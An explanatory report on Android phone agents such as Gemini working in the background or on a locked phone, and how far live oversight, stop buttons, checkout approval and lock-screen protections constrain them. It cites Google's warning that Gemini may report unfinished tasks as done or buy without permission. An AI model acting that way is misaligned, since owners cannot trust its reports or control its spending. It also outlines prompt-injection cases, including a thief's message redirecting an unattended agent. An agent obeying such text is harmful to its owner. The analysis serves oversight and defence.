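# Phone agents that keep working while the screen is locked or the user is away

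## What it means for a phone agent to run unattended

A phone agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks in a phone's apps for its owner. The owner types or speaks a request, such as reordering last week's groceries, and the agent opens the shopping app, finds the items and puts them in the cart. Google's assistant Gemini does this on recent Pixel and Samsung phones, and other companies have built similar systems. The job can take several minutes. Suppose the owner starts the order, then locks the phone and puts it in a pocket. The agent could stop, wait for the owner to come back, or keep filling the cart while the phone is locked.

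Whether a phone agent runs unattended matters because several of its protections depend on the owner watching the screen. An owner who is watching can catch a wrong item or an unwanted message. They may also catch the effects of a prompt injection, which is text in an app, message or web page that the agent mistakes for instructions. When no one is watching, only some safeguards keep working. The owner may be able to read a log of the agent's actions later, but it is far from clear that this can replace watching.

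### How a phone agent sees and acts

Most phone agents rely on screen automation, meaning they operate an app through its ordinary interface. Google's *Android Computer Control*, a guide to the Android framework for preinstalled assistants, describes how this works. The assistant captures a screenshot of the app, infers what to do next, and sends the app a tap, a swipe or some text. It then takes another screenshot and repeats the process. The app's developer does not have to change anything. The assistant can hand control to the user at any point, for instance to confirm a transaction.

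The simplest place to run this cycle is the visible screen, as in a prototype Google showed in 2025. Android Authority's *Android’s new Computer Control feature shows the Rabbit R1 was ahead* (2025) pointed out that a slow agent then occupies the phone while it works, and an incoming call or an alarm can interfere with its taps. A virtual display, which is a screen that exists only in software, avoids this problem by letting an app run without appearing on the phone's physical screen. Gemini uses a virtual display, and 9to5Google's *Gemini automation on Pixel 10, S26 can book rides and place orders* explained that the app runs on the phone while remote computers process what its virtual screen shows.

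Agents can also work without using the screen. Google's *Connect your app to the Android intelligence system* describes how developers can let an agent use their app's programmed actions, called AppFunctions, or connect directly to the company's servers. In *Gemini ran my errands on the Pixel 10*, Singh (2026) found that Gemini used direct connections for Gmail and Google Sheets, but tapped and scrolled through the Indian delivery app Blinkit to add groceries. Agents can also type text commands to the phone's operating system. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) compared three such agents with three screen-reading ones on 45 tasks selected to suit commands. Every command-line agent beat every screen-reading one, and the command-line agents took about half as many steps.

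Finally, the app can run on a remote server instead of the phone. The Rabbit R1, a handheld AI device from 2024, ran its apps entirely on its maker's servers. An order placed this way goes through even if the owner's phone is locked, switched off or lost, so locking the phone doesn't protect against the agent's mistakes. When an agent orders through an app on the phone, it can't use anything the lock blocks.

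### Background, locked and unattended

Product announcements and news reports often treat three conditions as one, though each can occur without the others. In background operation, the agent works in one app while the screen shows something else. In locked operation, the agent works while anyone who picks up the phone must unlock it with a PIN, fingerprint or face. In unattended operation, no one is following what the agent does, whether or not the phone is locked.

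| Visible screen | Phone | Is anyone following? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's app | Unlocked | Yes | The owner holds the phone and watches the cart fill |
| The agent's app | Unlocked | No | The owner leaves the phone on the kitchen table, cart showing, and goes to answer the door |
| Something else | Unlocked | Yes | The owner reads messages but keeps an eye on a small progress window |
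| Something else | Unlocked | No | The owner is absorbed in a film on the same phone |
| The agent's app, above the lock screen | Locked | Yes | A passenger watches the agent add a stop in a navigation app |
| The agent's app, above the lock screen | Locked | No | The same phone sits in the parked car while the agent is still changing the route |
| Lock screen or nothing | Locked | Yes | The phone is in a bag and its owner watches the agent's progress on a laptop |
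| Lock screen or nothing | Locked | No | The phone is in a pocket and its owner is in a meeting |

The laptop case is technically plausible. Android Authority found code in Android for copying the agent's display onto a second, interactive display, which would let someone at another device see the app and step in without disturbing the automation. The eight rows also simplify real use, since a person who glances at the phone every minute or so is somewhere between following and absent.

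It is useful to distinguish a locked phone from an unattended one because the risks differ. When an agent works on a locked phone, a thief or a curious colleague might see or control something that the lock should keep from them. An unattended agent can do harm without an outsider's involvement, for example by ordering the wrong item, and a stronger lock would not prevent that.

### What a phone lock protects

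A phone's lock checks who is present. In the Android code that Android Authority examined, the owner must unlock the device before an automation session can begin. The agent then relies on that unlock as proof of identity, possibly after the owner has walked away.

The lock also hides content. The Android Open Source Project's *Lock screen*, guidance for phone makers, requires a locked device to conceal information on all its displays, except for apps that have opted in to appear on top of the lock screen. An agent that works from screenshots may therefore have nothing to read or tap. One way around this is Android's always-unlocked display, a virtual display that stays usable when the rest of the phone locks.

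Locking a phone covers the screen and makes some encryption keys unavailable. How many depends on whether anyone has unlocked the phone since it last restarted. Security specialists call the two states "before first unlock" and "after first unlock". AppleInsider's *Apple encryption is a balance between user convenience and total security* noted that an iPhone is difficult to get into before first unlock, even with advanced forensic tools.

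The Android Open Source Project describes two kinds of storage. Device-encrypted storage is open to apps as soon as the phone starts, so alarms can ring and calls can come in after an overnight restart. Credential-encrypted storage, where apps keep their data by default, opens only when the user first enters the PIN, pattern or password after a restart. It then normally stays open when the screen locks again. For more protection, developers can use keys introduced by Google (2018) that an app cannot use for decryption while the screen is locked. These are meant for sensitive data that arrives when the owner is not using the phone. A later revision of Android's source code, in a copy hosted by the e Foundation, describes such a key more broadly as authorized only while the device is unlocked.

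iPhones sort files into classes, which Apple's *Data Protection classes* sets out. For files under Complete Protection, the phone discards the key shortly after locking, within 10 seconds if the owner has set it to require a passcode immediately. A second class lets an app go on writing a file behind the lock, such as a mail attachment that is still downloading, and wipes that file's key from memory once the file closes. The default for other companies' apps is weaker. Its key becomes available at the first unlock and remains in memory when the phone locks again, so the encryption mainly guards against attacks that involve a restart. A fourth class protects files only with keys stored on the device, which leaves them readable even before the first unlock. Passwords and login tokens sit in a separate store, the keychain, with similar settings. A comment in Mozilla's code for iOS recommends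 the "after first unlock" setting for items that background apps need.

Encryption blocks the grocery order mainly if the phone restarted overnight and nobody has unlocked it since, because the shopping app normally cannot read its own files in that state. If the owner unlocked the phone at breakfast and then put it in a pocket, the app's data and login are probably still readable. The remaining obstacles are the covered screen, any data that a developer has deliberately tied to an unlocked phone, and any rules that the agent's maker has built into it.

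### What live oversight asks of a person

Live oversight means that a person notices what the agent is doing, understands it and can stop it in time. Dhanorkar (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, studied software developers who use coding agents and found that they also set limits beforehand, plan jointly with the agent and review its work afterwards. A phone's owner can still do these things if they are away while the agent runs, but live oversight requires someone to be present.

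A user who is present can still miss a problem, because noticing it takes attention to the right part of the screen at the right moment. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports from a preliminary study of 12 people that users are often unaware of lapses in their oversight as they happen, even if they can describe them later. Supervision did help in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), a study of interfaces that manipulate users into choices they would not otherwise make. Participants were less likely to fall for the tricks in 14 of 16 tasks when they supervised an agent, but they also narrowed their attention to the agent's chosen path and had to divide it between the agent's written plan and its live actions.

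Understanding an agent's work requires knowing what the owner wanted and what has happened so far. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) points out that a user has to find and define a problem before any control is useful. If an agent picks museum tickets for the wrong day, a stop button helps only a user who remembers the right day and notices the mistake. In the paper's first study, 12 employees of a large technology firm ran a web-browsing agent on several tasks at once, including a pizza order. One participant had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The agent's text record listed three items added to the cart, but the cart held two. The participant was present and checking the agent's work, but relied on the record and not the cart itself.

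To stop a phone agent's mistake, the user needs a control within reach and time to use it before the mistake becomes irreversible. The user may have minutes to remove a wrong item from a cart, but cannot take back a message to a driver once the agent sends it. Google warns in *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps* that users may be unable to stop a scheduled action that runs while they are offline.

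A user who pockets the phone stops noticing what the agent does, and so can't respond when something goes wrong. A notification can call the user back, but only for problems the software has detected. Requiring final approval means the agent can't complete a step such as a payment until the user confirms or performs it, so an order stays unpaid until the user responds. Singh found that Gemini left the final payment to the user. Final approval protects only that step, and only if the user reads the checkout page.

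### The case for leaving an agent alone

Google's help page *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps* calls monitoring the most important way to protect against risk, but it also tells users that Gemini keeps working after they close the chat. There are good reasons to want an agent that can work unattended.

The most obvious reason to run a phone agent unattended is that agents are slow. *Turing Test on Screen* (2026) measured pauses between actions of 5 to 10 seconds for ByteDance's UI-TARS model and up to 50 to 80 seconds for Mobile-Agent-E, while people's pauses cluster near zero. In *MAS-Bench* (2025), experienced users taking the most efficient route they could needed an average of 9.27 steps for a task in one app and 17.66 for a task across several. At that number of steps, a one-app task would take UI-TARS roughly 45 to 95 seconds and Mobile-Agent-E 8 to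 12 minutes. A task across several apps would take Mobile-Agent-E 15 to 24 minutes. These estimates are rough, and they are too low if the agent takes detours.

Running the model on the phone keeps screenshots off remote servers, but it isn't necessarily faster. *MobileExplorer* (2026) found that on-device agents spend tens of seconds planning each step and one or two seconds on the tap. *Gemini task automation is slow, clunky, and super impressive* (Johnson, 2026) describes a nine-minute wait for Gemini, a released product, to order dinner.

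A phone agent that takes nine minutes on a task the user could do faster by hand saves time only if the user doesn't have to watch it. Google promoted this benefit in *Let Gemini handle your multi-step daily tasks on Android* (2026), promising that Gemini would work in the background and leave owners free to use their phones. Users seem to want this too. Eight of the 12 participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study said they would like to leave the agent running, do something else and come back to review the result, largely because of the delays. Faster models will weaken this argument but not remove it, since even a one-minute task takes a minute of attention if the user has to watch.

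Speed matters less to people who cannot easily operate a screen. A blind user may find a shopping app with badly labelled buttons slow or impossible to use, and an instruction to watch the agent's taps is of little use to them. The evidence is mixed and comes mostly from computers rather than phones. *Are We There Yet?* (Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,258 commands from eight blind people who used a desktop agent for three weeks. GPT-5, an OpenAI model since overtaken by newer ones, succeeded on 52.5% of them. An agent that fails that often needs checking, and the people who have to check it are the ones who already have difficulty using the screen.

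*Morae* (2025), a system for blind and low-vision users, addresses part of the problem by having the agent pause when it reaches a choice that belongs to the user. The user can then make those decisions without following every tap. But if the phone is in a pocket, the agent can't finish a task such as a grocery order until the user answers.

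## Google's Gemini: tasks that continue after the user looks away

Google announced Gemini's screen automation in February 2026 for ordering food, buying groceries and booking rides. Gemini works on the task without the user and hands it back near the end, usually at the checkout page. Until then, much of the user's protection comes from things they can look at or tap, and how well these work depends on where the user is.

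### From command to checkout

To add milk and eggs to a grocery cart, a Pixel owner holds down the power button or says "Hey Google", then makes the request. According to Google's help page, if the grocery service has a direct connection to Gemini, Gemini uses that without operating the app on screen. Otherwise it opens the app. It may first ask for missing details, and it may draw up an action plan that the owner can correct with another message. A misunderstanding is easier to catch now, while the owner is still holding the phone, than later.

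Gemini also needs permission to read and operate other apps. Google's help page describes a setting with three choices, "Always allow", "Ask every time" and "Do not allow". Singh could not find that setting on a Pixel 10 in November 2026. Instead, a small pop-up appeared after the command, once for each app. In *Android's Agentic Future*, a post about the security of its phone AI, Google promised switches for individual apps later in 2026. These permissions still protect an owner who has left, because they limit which apps Gemini can enter.

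The app then runs out of sight in a virtual window. Sameer Samat, who runs Android at Google, described the window as a container that keeps the agent from using other apps, according to Android Authority's *Google shares more details about Android Halo and how it'll work* (2026). This restriction applies whether or not anyone is watching, but Gemini could still do the wrong thing inside the grocery app, which may hold the owner's address, order history and saved cards.

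While Gemini works, the phone shows a live notification. Tapping "View progress" opens a live picture of the virtual window, and "Take control" lets the owner operate the app there by hand. The owner can stop the task by tapping "Stop task" in the notification, or by tapping "Stop response" and then "Stop task" in the chat. Gemini can handle more than one task at a time, up to a limit that Google's help page does not specify, so the owner may have several windows to track.

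When the cart is ready, Gemini prompts the owner to check the order and pay. Google's launch announcement showed a notification headed "Finish up your task", with a button that opened the delivery app DoorDash. If the owner never comes back, the items may stay in the cart.

### The spread from February to November 2026

Google announced the feature on 25 February as a beta for the Pixel 10, Pixel 10 Pro and Samsung Galaxy S26 series, at first in the United States and South Korea. Android Central's *Gemini on the Pixel 10 can now handle tasks* listed six supported apps when the feature reached American Pixels: Lyft, Uber, Uber Eats, Grubhub, DoorDash and Starbucks. In an early trial, 9to5Google's reviewer judged that Gemini was not really faster than filling the cart by hand, but saw the benefit in being able to do other things while it worked.

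Google later made screen automation part of Gemini Intelligence, its name for a wider set of AI features on expensive phones. The Pixel 11 series had task automation from its launch, and a November update brought it to Pixel 10 phones in India, Japan and the United Kingdom. On 10 November, Google announced on its blog that Gemini Intelligence was also coming to Motorola's Signature 27 (Thirumalai, 2026, *Gemini Intelligence*). Three days later, Shaik (2026) reported a much longer list of supported apps for Galaxy phones in *Gemini's AI task automation will work with dozens of apps*.

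The range of tasks is also growing. Google's *A smarter, more proactive Android with Gemini Intelligence* describes Gemini reserving a front-row bike in a spin class, and finding a course syllabus in Gmail and then putting the required books in a cart. The syllabus task spans two apps, and if Gemini misread a title in the email, the error would carry through to the purchase.

Singh tested the released feature on a Pixel 10 in a hands-on article published on 27 November. Singh first asked Gemini to find rides to the airport in Uber and report whether prices were unusually high. Gemini checked the available cars, listed the price of each and reported that no surge pricing applied. It then added groceries in Blinkit and repeated a coffee order from several weeks earlier in Zomato, an Indian food delivery app. The results of both these tasks were satisfactory, though they took some back-and-forth.

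Singh is one reviewer who tried a handful of errands, and he reports no success rate. The review also didn't test unattended operation, because Singh was fascinated by the novelty and kept watching Gemini's progress in a small window. The back-and-forth with Gemini matters more when the user is away. Each time Gemini needs an answer, the task either waits for the user or continues on a guess that the user isn't there to correct.

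### Google's advice to keep watching

In June 2026, Google said on a help page that Gemini keeps working after the chat closes, but it also advised users to monitor tasks. It warned that its other safeguards do not guarantee safety and held users responsible for what Gemini does during a task, including mistakes and unexpected purchases. The page still listed only the United States and Korea at that time.

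The launch announcement contains the same tension. It promises work in the background, but a footnote below tells users to "Supervise closely, interrupt when needed." On *Task Assistance with Gemini*, a page for phone shoppers, Google invites buyers to watch the progress on their screen and also to save their mental energy.

Reporters interpreted this differently. Android Authority's *Gemini wants to help you book a cab* (2026) said Pixel owners would need to keep an eye on Gemini. eWeek's *Google Expands Gemini on Android and Pixel With App-Running AI Feature* went further, saying Google was not introducing software that takes control in the background, since users were meant to see each step. eWeek's description fits the safety advice but not the product, which Google advertised as working in the background.

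The two instructions do not strictly contradict each other, because someone who closes the chat and switches to another app can still open the live view from the notification. Google also asks for extra care with important tasks and wherever a mistake could be a problem, and it advises against using screen automation for emergencies or tasks involving sensitive information. On this reading, an owner might reasonably half-watch a coffee order but follow a large grocery delivery closely.

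Users have to judge the stakes before the task starts, which is difficult because even a coffee order that looks harmless can be dangerous if the app contains a prompt injection they have never seen. Making users responsible for mistakes also fits poorly with the product's purpose, because Google offers to take over the errand but users would have to watch it closely to catch those mistakes.

### What the indicators show, and to whom

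Many owners who aren't watching Gemini are still looking at the phone or carrying it, and for them the details of each progress indicator matter. Progress indicators and stop buttons are almost useless to an owner who has left the room with the phone on silent.

The simplest indicator is a chip, a small marker at the top of the screen. Google's security post states that the chip stays there when the user leaves the live view and that the user cannot dismiss it. A user reading messages can therefore see that Gemini is still working, and an accidental swipe won't remove the chip. The chip shows that Gemini is running, but the user has to open the live view to catch a mistake such as picking the wrong milk. An app that fills the whole screen, such as a video player, may also cover the chip.

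The live notification opens the live view and includes the stop button. Google tells app developers that users can follow a task through either the notification or the live view and can switch to manual control at any point, though this assumes the user has the phone in hand.

Neither the help page nor the security post covers a locked phone, an always-on display (the dim clock and icons that some phones show while asleep) or a watch. Android phones can show notifications on the lock screen, often with the details hidden, so the live notification may well appear there, but "Stop task" might still require a PIN. There is a good case for letting it work without one, because a stranger who picked up the phone could do little worse with it than cancel an order. That argument does not apply to "View progress" and "Take control", which would open the owner's account to the stranger. Whether Gemini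 can keep operating an app while the phone is locked depends on the underlying Android framework and on Gemini's own lock-screen setting.

A watch could help most, since it stays in view while the phone is in a pocket. To support live oversight, it would have to show Gemini's next action or any question that needs the owner's answer, and let the owner stop the task.

Google's *Stay in sync with your agent with Android Halo* previewed a more capable indicator in May 2026. Android Halo would show an agent's progress at the top of any screen. Samat later said it would have its own place in the status bar, the strip with the clock and battery icon. Agents could post updates and results there and ask the user questions, and the user could shrink a task's virtual window into it. Someone reading the news could answer a question about milk without going back to Gemini. The chip does not appear to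 allow such replies.

Halo may be easier to hide than the chip, however. In July, Android Authority's *Worried about status bar clutter with Android Halo* (2026) reported on unfinished Android code for a setting that would let users hide the agent's icon. The code also made the icon depend on a feature named "Agent Task", which some phones would not support. The setting had not been released, and Google may change or drop it. If Google releases it and Halo replaces the chip, users could turn off an indicator that Google now describes as impossible to dismiss.

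Google does not appear to have released Halo by early December 2026. In May, Google promised it for later that year, and Droid Life (2026) reported that it would arrive in Android 17 in the fall. *Android 18 Goes Official* (Kellen, 2026), which described the first test version of the next Android on 4 December, did not list Halo among the changes. This is weak evidence, because Kellen also notes that Google tends to hold back visible features until later test versions. Even if Halo arrives on schedule, it would do little for someone whose phone is in a bag, because its announced design is for people who are using their phones.

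### How much a late stop costs

A simple calculation shows when a stop button is worth having. Suppose that Gemini has gone wrong and that every action it takes from then on is unwanted. The number of unwanted actions before the owner stops it is:

**the smaller of: actions remaining, and action rate × (time to notice + time to react)**

In a hypothetical example, not based on measurements of Gemini, a task needs 18 actions and the agent makes a mistake on the sixth, such as opening the wrong store. At one action every 10 seconds, the remaining 12 actions take two minutes.

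An owner who is watching needs 10 seconds to notice the mistake and tap "Stop task", and the agent takes one more action in that time. Another owner comes back 40 minutes after the mistake and needs the same 10 seconds. That is enough time for 241 actions, but the agent had only 12 left and finished them within two minutes. The stop button had therefore been useless for 38 minutes when the owner returned.

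With these numbers, an owner who returns after three minutes is therefore no better off than one who returns after 40. An alert that brought the owner back within one minute would prevent half of the unwanted actions. So a notification that makes a sound when something looks wrong can be far more useful than a silent icon, if the software detects the problem.

The agent's speed changes the result as well:

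| Total delay before the stop | One action a minute | One action every 10 seconds | One action a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds (owner is watching) | Fewer than 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 1 minute (an alert calls the owner back) | 1 | 6 | 12 |
| 40 minutes (owner is away) | 12 | 12 | 12 |

The first two speeds are roughly in the range that researchers have measured for phone agents. The third is hypothetical, but agents are getting faster. At one action a second, the owner who watches closely prevents only two of 12 unwanted actions. Slow agents are tedious to supervise, but their slowness gives a supervisor time to act. If agents become much faster, a stop button will be much less useful, even to people who never look away, and owners will have to rely more on pauses built into the task.

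The formula treats all actions alike, but some actions in a real task can do more harm than others. Eleven of the 12 might be harmless scrolling and the twelfth a message to a stranger. The formula also assumes that an owner who sees a mistake will recognise it. If they don't, the result is the same as if they had been away.

### What final approval still prevents

Final approval reduces the number of actions the agent can take before it has to wait for the owner. The owner doesn't react any faster, but if the approval step works, a 40-minute delay does no more damage than a one-minute delay.

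If the phone's owner is in a meeting and misses a progress notification, Gemini carries on with the task. Missing a request for approval only delays the order, which may be trivial for groceries but a real nuisance for a ride to the airport.

Google's clearest safeguard is on payment. Google says in the security post that it designed Gemini to require confirmation before a purchase, and Gemini did so in Singh's test. If Gemini puts four cartons of milk in the cart instead of one while the owner is away, they can still correct the order before paying. But someone who returns to a finished cart 40 minutes later may have forgotten the details of the request, and Google warns that Gemini sometimes reports a task as done when it isn't.

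Google lists completing a purchase without the user's permission among Gemini's possible mistakes. It says Gemini "may" pause and ask the user to take control to enter a password, sign in, create an account or finalise a transaction, but does not guarantee that it will.

Approval at checkout comes too late for actions that have already taken effect. If Gemini messages a driver with the wrong pickup point, the driver may head there before the owner sees a request to pay. A changed delivery address is easier to catch, since it will usually appear on the checkout page. But if the app saves the wrong address to the owner's account, it can remain there even after the owner abandons the cart, and a later order might go to that address.

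Google writes that Gemini "aims to ask" for confirmation before sending a message or changing details such as an address. When this works, it protects an absent owner in the same way as the payment step, because Gemini waits. But the system must first recognise that the action needs confirmation. This may be harder than recognising a payment page, which is fairly distinctive, because a tap that changes an address in one of dozens of apps with different layouts may look much like any other tap.

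Prompt injection increases the risk that Gemini will act without approval. Google gives examples of what a malicious instruction could make an agent do, including placing an order without confirmation, changing the delivery address and sending messages through the app. The confirmations are meant to catch these same actions. If Gemini itself decides when to ask, text that misleads it about the task might also mislead it about the need for approval. Protection is stronger if separate software enforces the pause. Google does not explain on the help page which approach it uses, though it wrote in the security post that it was building new safeguards into Android against prompt injection.

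Some commitments involve no payment. If Gemini reserves the wrong gym class, a user with a prepaid membership can lose a class credit without seeing a checkout page. Google tells users to complete the final step themselves and gives confirming a ride as an example, which suggests that it means more than payments. As Gemini moves beyond shopping and rides, how well this protects users will depend on how broadly Google defines a final step.

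### Gemini Tasks, which runs on Google's servers

Google also offers an agent that runs even when the phone is switched off. It introduced Gemini Spark in May 2026 as an assistant that works around the clock, and has since renamed it Gemini Tasks. Singh uses it to draft Gmail replies, edit spreadsheets, watch for expected emails and follow up with customer support. Much of this work is waiting, which a person would not want to supervise.

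In November, Google began offering Gemini Tasks free in the United States, Japan, Korea, Canada, Australia and India, according to AndroidGuys' *Gemini Tasks Goes Free, Bringing Calls, Appointments, and Purchases to More Users* (2026). Its more advanced abilities launch first in the United States. Gemini can phone businesses, arrange appointments, analyse bills and shop with Google Pay. It does this work in isolated environments on Google's servers.

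Payment has different limits from screen automation, and they can allow a purchase while the owner is away. Users can set spending caps, and Google designed the system to request "confirmation or preapproval" before it buys anything. Confirmation requires the owner to respond at the time, while preapproval lets the owner agree in advance and then leave. The cap then has to serve as the safeguard that the checkout page provides in screen automation. It limits the cost of a mistake even when the owner isn't watching, but it doesn't prevent the mistake. If the owner preapproves a phone charger and sets a limit of $40, Gemini might buy one with the wrong plug, but a working cap would keep the loss to $40.

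Google has added other checks that do not depend on the user's attention. According to AndroidGuys, the system scans outside content for malicious instructions and independently reviews consequential actions. For sensitive sign-ins, it can hand the browser to the user. In the United States, Google's password manager can fill in logins the user has approved without showing the passwords to the AI models, so the task does not have to wait for the user to enter them.

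Gemini's calling feature is not available in Indiana, Louisiana, Minnesota, Montana or Nebraska. A call is harder to undo than adding an item to a cart. If Gemini books a repair for the wrong day, the shop may reserve the time immediately, and the user has to call again to cancel it. A spending cap doesn't prevent this kind of mistake because there is no charge at the time of booking.

AndroidGuys does not describe a stop control for Gemini Tasks. Users start a task by switching the Gemini home screen from "Chat" to "Task", so they probably cancel one in the app too. The cancel command has to reach Google's servers, so Google's warning that Gemini Agent users may be unable to stop scheduled actions while offline presumably applies here too. Halo is due to show the status of these server tasks at the top of the phone's screen, but if the battery runs out, the owner could not check or cancel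 a task from that phone, and the task could continue.

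## Android's virtual display that stays unlocked when the phone locks

Unlike Gemini Tasks, screen automation takes place in an app on the phone, and Android normally hides that app when the phone locks. To get around this, an assistant can ask to work on an always-unlocked display.

### The rule and its exception

In its guidance for phone makers, the Android Open Source Project describes the locked state as global. Pressing the power button should lock every internal and external screen, and it should be obvious to the user whether the device is locked. Android 10 extended the lock screen to all public secondary displays, such as a connected monitor, so that an attacker holding the device cannot read data from an unlocked screen.

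Android doesn't draw the lock screen on private displays, which belong to a single app. By default it hides the apps running there instead, and leaves the display's owner responsible for protecting the content.

By default, a virtual device has the same lock state as the phone's physical screen, as Sargent noted in *Rename LOCK_STATE_ALWAYS_LOCKED to LOCK_STATE_DEFAULT*. Sargent's *Add a flag for allowing always unlocked virtual displays*, a change to Android's source code, defined an exception for a virtual display that is always unlocked and never shows the lock screen. This display must be outside the group of displays that includes the phone's main screen. Creating one requires a permission that Android reserves for software signed with the system's own certificate, and a separate setting controls whether even that software may do so.

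Windows on an always-unlocked display remain visible and interactive when the phone locks, according to Komsiyski's bug fix, *Respect always unlocked displays when keyguard is shown*. Android previously treated every secondary display as empty whenever the lock screen appeared, and the fix corrected this for always-unlocked displays. The owner of a locked phone may see only the lock screen while an app on the virtual display still accepts taps. This fits poorly with the rule that the locked state should be obvious.

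Android's always-unlocked option is older than today's phone agents. Lam's *Add params object to createVirtualDevice* includes it in code with a 2021 copyright notice. Android Authority reported that the same virtual-device system supports App Streaming, which shows an Android phone's apps on a Chromebook. With App Streaming, a person at the laptop operates the app, even if the phone is locked and in a bag, whereas an agent may operate an app with no one at either device.

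Android is stricter with ordinary apps. Komsiyski's *Auto-stop MediaProjection when screen is locked* made Android end screen capture when the phone locks, except for bug-report tools and apps with permission to record sensitive content. A developer complained on the Google Issue Tracker that locking the phone broke an app for mirroring it to a monitor, because Android removed the app's virtual display even if the app tried to keep it.

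### A Computer Control session, step by step

Computer Control is Android's framework for preinstalled assistants. To use it, an assistant must hold a privileged permission. Android Authority found that this permission is open only to apps whose signing certificates are on a list in the operating system. An ordinary Play Store app can't get it by asking the user.

The assistant then requests a session for up to six target apps, which it operates one after another. According to Google's guide, only one session can be active at a time. Software developer utzcoz (2026) analysed the source code in March and found a limit of five, which is more consistent with Google's statement that Gemini can handle more than one task at a time.

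Android now asks the user for permission, offering much the same three choices as Gemini's setting. The dialog that utzcoz examined guards against apps that trick the user into tapping a button hidden beneath another window, but it has no PIN field, so it doesn't check who gave permission.

Android also refuses to start a session if the phone is locked. Komsiyski refined this check in *Check isDeviceLocked instead of isKeyguardLocked*. Android previously checked whether the lock screen was showing, which can happen even after the phone has recognised its owner's face. It now checks whether the phone is actually locked. The refusal is temporary, and the assistant can try again later.

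If the phone passes these checks, Android creates a virtual display with a virtual touchscreen, keyboard and directional pad. The assistant operates the grocery app there, but it does not control the virtual device freely. *Move the core computer control logic to system server*, from e Foundation, shows that Android's central system process manages the session and gives the assistant a limited set of operations. In the stricter of two modes that utzcoz found, only the target apps can open on the display. The looser mode blocks little except the system component that grants permissions.

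The framework also limits the agent's speed. After each action, it waits for the app to settle before signalling that the screen is stable. According to utzcoz, the wait is two seconds after a tap and three after an app launch, and the code marks this method as temporary. An assistant that waits for the signal can therefore tap at most once every two seconds, however fast its AI model is.

The owner can watch the order on a copy of the agent's display, which has its own touchscreen, and can tap in the app there if the assistant enables it. If the owner opens the grocery app from the home screen instead, Android warns that an agent is using it. In *Android 16 QPR3 adds ‘Screen automation’ on Pixel 10 for ‘computer use’*, 9to5Google found a button for this warning labelled "Stop task & open app" and a notice that stopping might lose the agent's progress.

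At checkout, the assistant can hand the app over to the user by moving it to the phone's main screen. If the phone is locked, the owner probably has to unlock it first. *Add a dialog prompting the user to unlock keyguard* (Komsiyski, 2024) added a message for when Android redirects an app from a virtual device to the main screen of a locked phone. If Computer Control uses the same message, the agent could fill the cart while the phone is locked, but someone would have to unlock it to see the checkout page and pay.

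### What Google has built and what it has released

In October 2025, Android Authority examined a test version of Android 16 and found that an assistant requesting a session must specify whether its display should stay unlocked and interactive after the phone locks. If it does, the phone only has to be unlocked at the start. In a copy of the code hosted by the e Foundation, the option is off unless the assistant turns it on.

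The assistant's developer makes this choice, and the user may not know about it. According to the permission text that 9to5Google found, the app could see and interact with other apps "even when the apps are in the background". The text did not mention a locked phone, so a user could reasonably agree to it and still expect the agent to stop when they locked the phone.

Later code suggests that Google plans to tell users that apps can work while the screen is locked. In July 2026, Android Authority's *Locked device?* (2026) confirmed that the website Nerd's Chalk had found new text in Companion Device Manager, the part of Android that manages paired devices. The text describes a "Screen automation" feature that would let an app see and interact with apps the user had allowed, "even if the screen is locked". It also tells users that they can turn such features on or off in Android's settings.

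The new text also asks the user to confirm a PIN when pairing a trusted app with a device. The code has separate messages for the device that starts the pairing and the device that responds, which suggests that the PIN could be a temporary number for matching the two, as in Bluetooth pairing, and not the PIN that unlocks the phone. Android Authority took the text to mean that users would enter their own PIN, and presented this as reassurance for anyone worried about apps accessing a locked device. Confirming a temporary number would only show that someone has access to both devices, and that person could be a thief or a colleague. The messages would also suit an assistant on a laptop that operates apps on a phone. Android Authority thought the feature might come to Googlebooks, Google's new laptops, but found no direct evidence.

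TuttoAndroid's *Android 17 QPR2 nasconde indizi su nuove capacità degli agenti IA* (2026) reported that the text was in the first beta of QPR2, a quarterly update to Android 17, and that the phone had to be unlocked at the time for the agent to work in the background. It also suggested that a second feature, which makes recommendations based on what is on the screen, would work on a locked device, though the description of that feature does not mention locking.

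Google does not appear to have released locked screen automation by early December 2026. Singh's closely watched test in November doesn't show what happens after the phone locks. The July text alone is weak evidence of a coming release, and Android Authority warned that the feature might never reach the public. Predictions about unreleased features are uncertain. For example, Google included App Lock, which requires a fingerprint, face or PIN to open a chosen app, in a QPR2 beta in August but removed it when the update became stable a month later, according to Kellen (2026), in *App Lock is Back on Android 17*.

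| Capability | Evidence | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| An agent operates an app on a virtual display | Google's developer guide and tests of Gemini | Released |
| The agent's display stays usable after the phone locks | An option in Android's source code | Built into the framework, but with no public confirmation that Gemini uses it |
| Users pair a trusted app by PIN and allow it to work while the screen is locked | Text in a July 2026 beta | No sign of a public release |

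The cases below assume that an assistant has turned on the always-unlocked option. They follow from how the code and the phone's other protections work, but nobody appears to have published tests of them.

### A stolen phone and a borrowed one

Suppose a thief takes a locked phone from its owner's bag while the agent is ordering groceries. The lock keeps the thief out of the phone's main screen and prevents the assistant from starting a new session. But the agent can continue its existing session in the grocery app, with access to the owner's address and order history. The thief can't see the agent's display, but without the phone, the owner can't press its stop button.

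If the thief snatches the phone while the owner is using it, the main screen is unlocked too. The thief could watch the agent through the live view, take control of the grocery app, or open any other app without its own lock. Bayton's *New in Android 17 for enterprise* (2026), a guide for IT administrators, describes two protections for this situation, both on by default in Android 17. Theft Detection Lock uses motion sensors and machine learning to recognise a snatch and lock the phone immediately. Remote Lock lets the owner lock the phone from any other device using their phone number.

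These protections lock out the thief, but may not stop the agent. utzcoz lists three ways a session can close: the assistant's process ends, the assistant closes the session, or the system terminates it. Locking the phone is not one of them, and an always-unlocked display is meant to stay unlocked when the phone locks. Android could still terminate the session when it suspects a theft. It probably should, because an owner who may want a grocery order to continue after pressing the power button almost certainly wants everything to stop if the phone has just been stolen.

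A thief might also influence the agent without unlocking the phone. If the task includes reading messages, the thief could send one containing a prompt injection. The lock screen blocks the thief's taps, but the phone still receives messages from anyone who knows its number.

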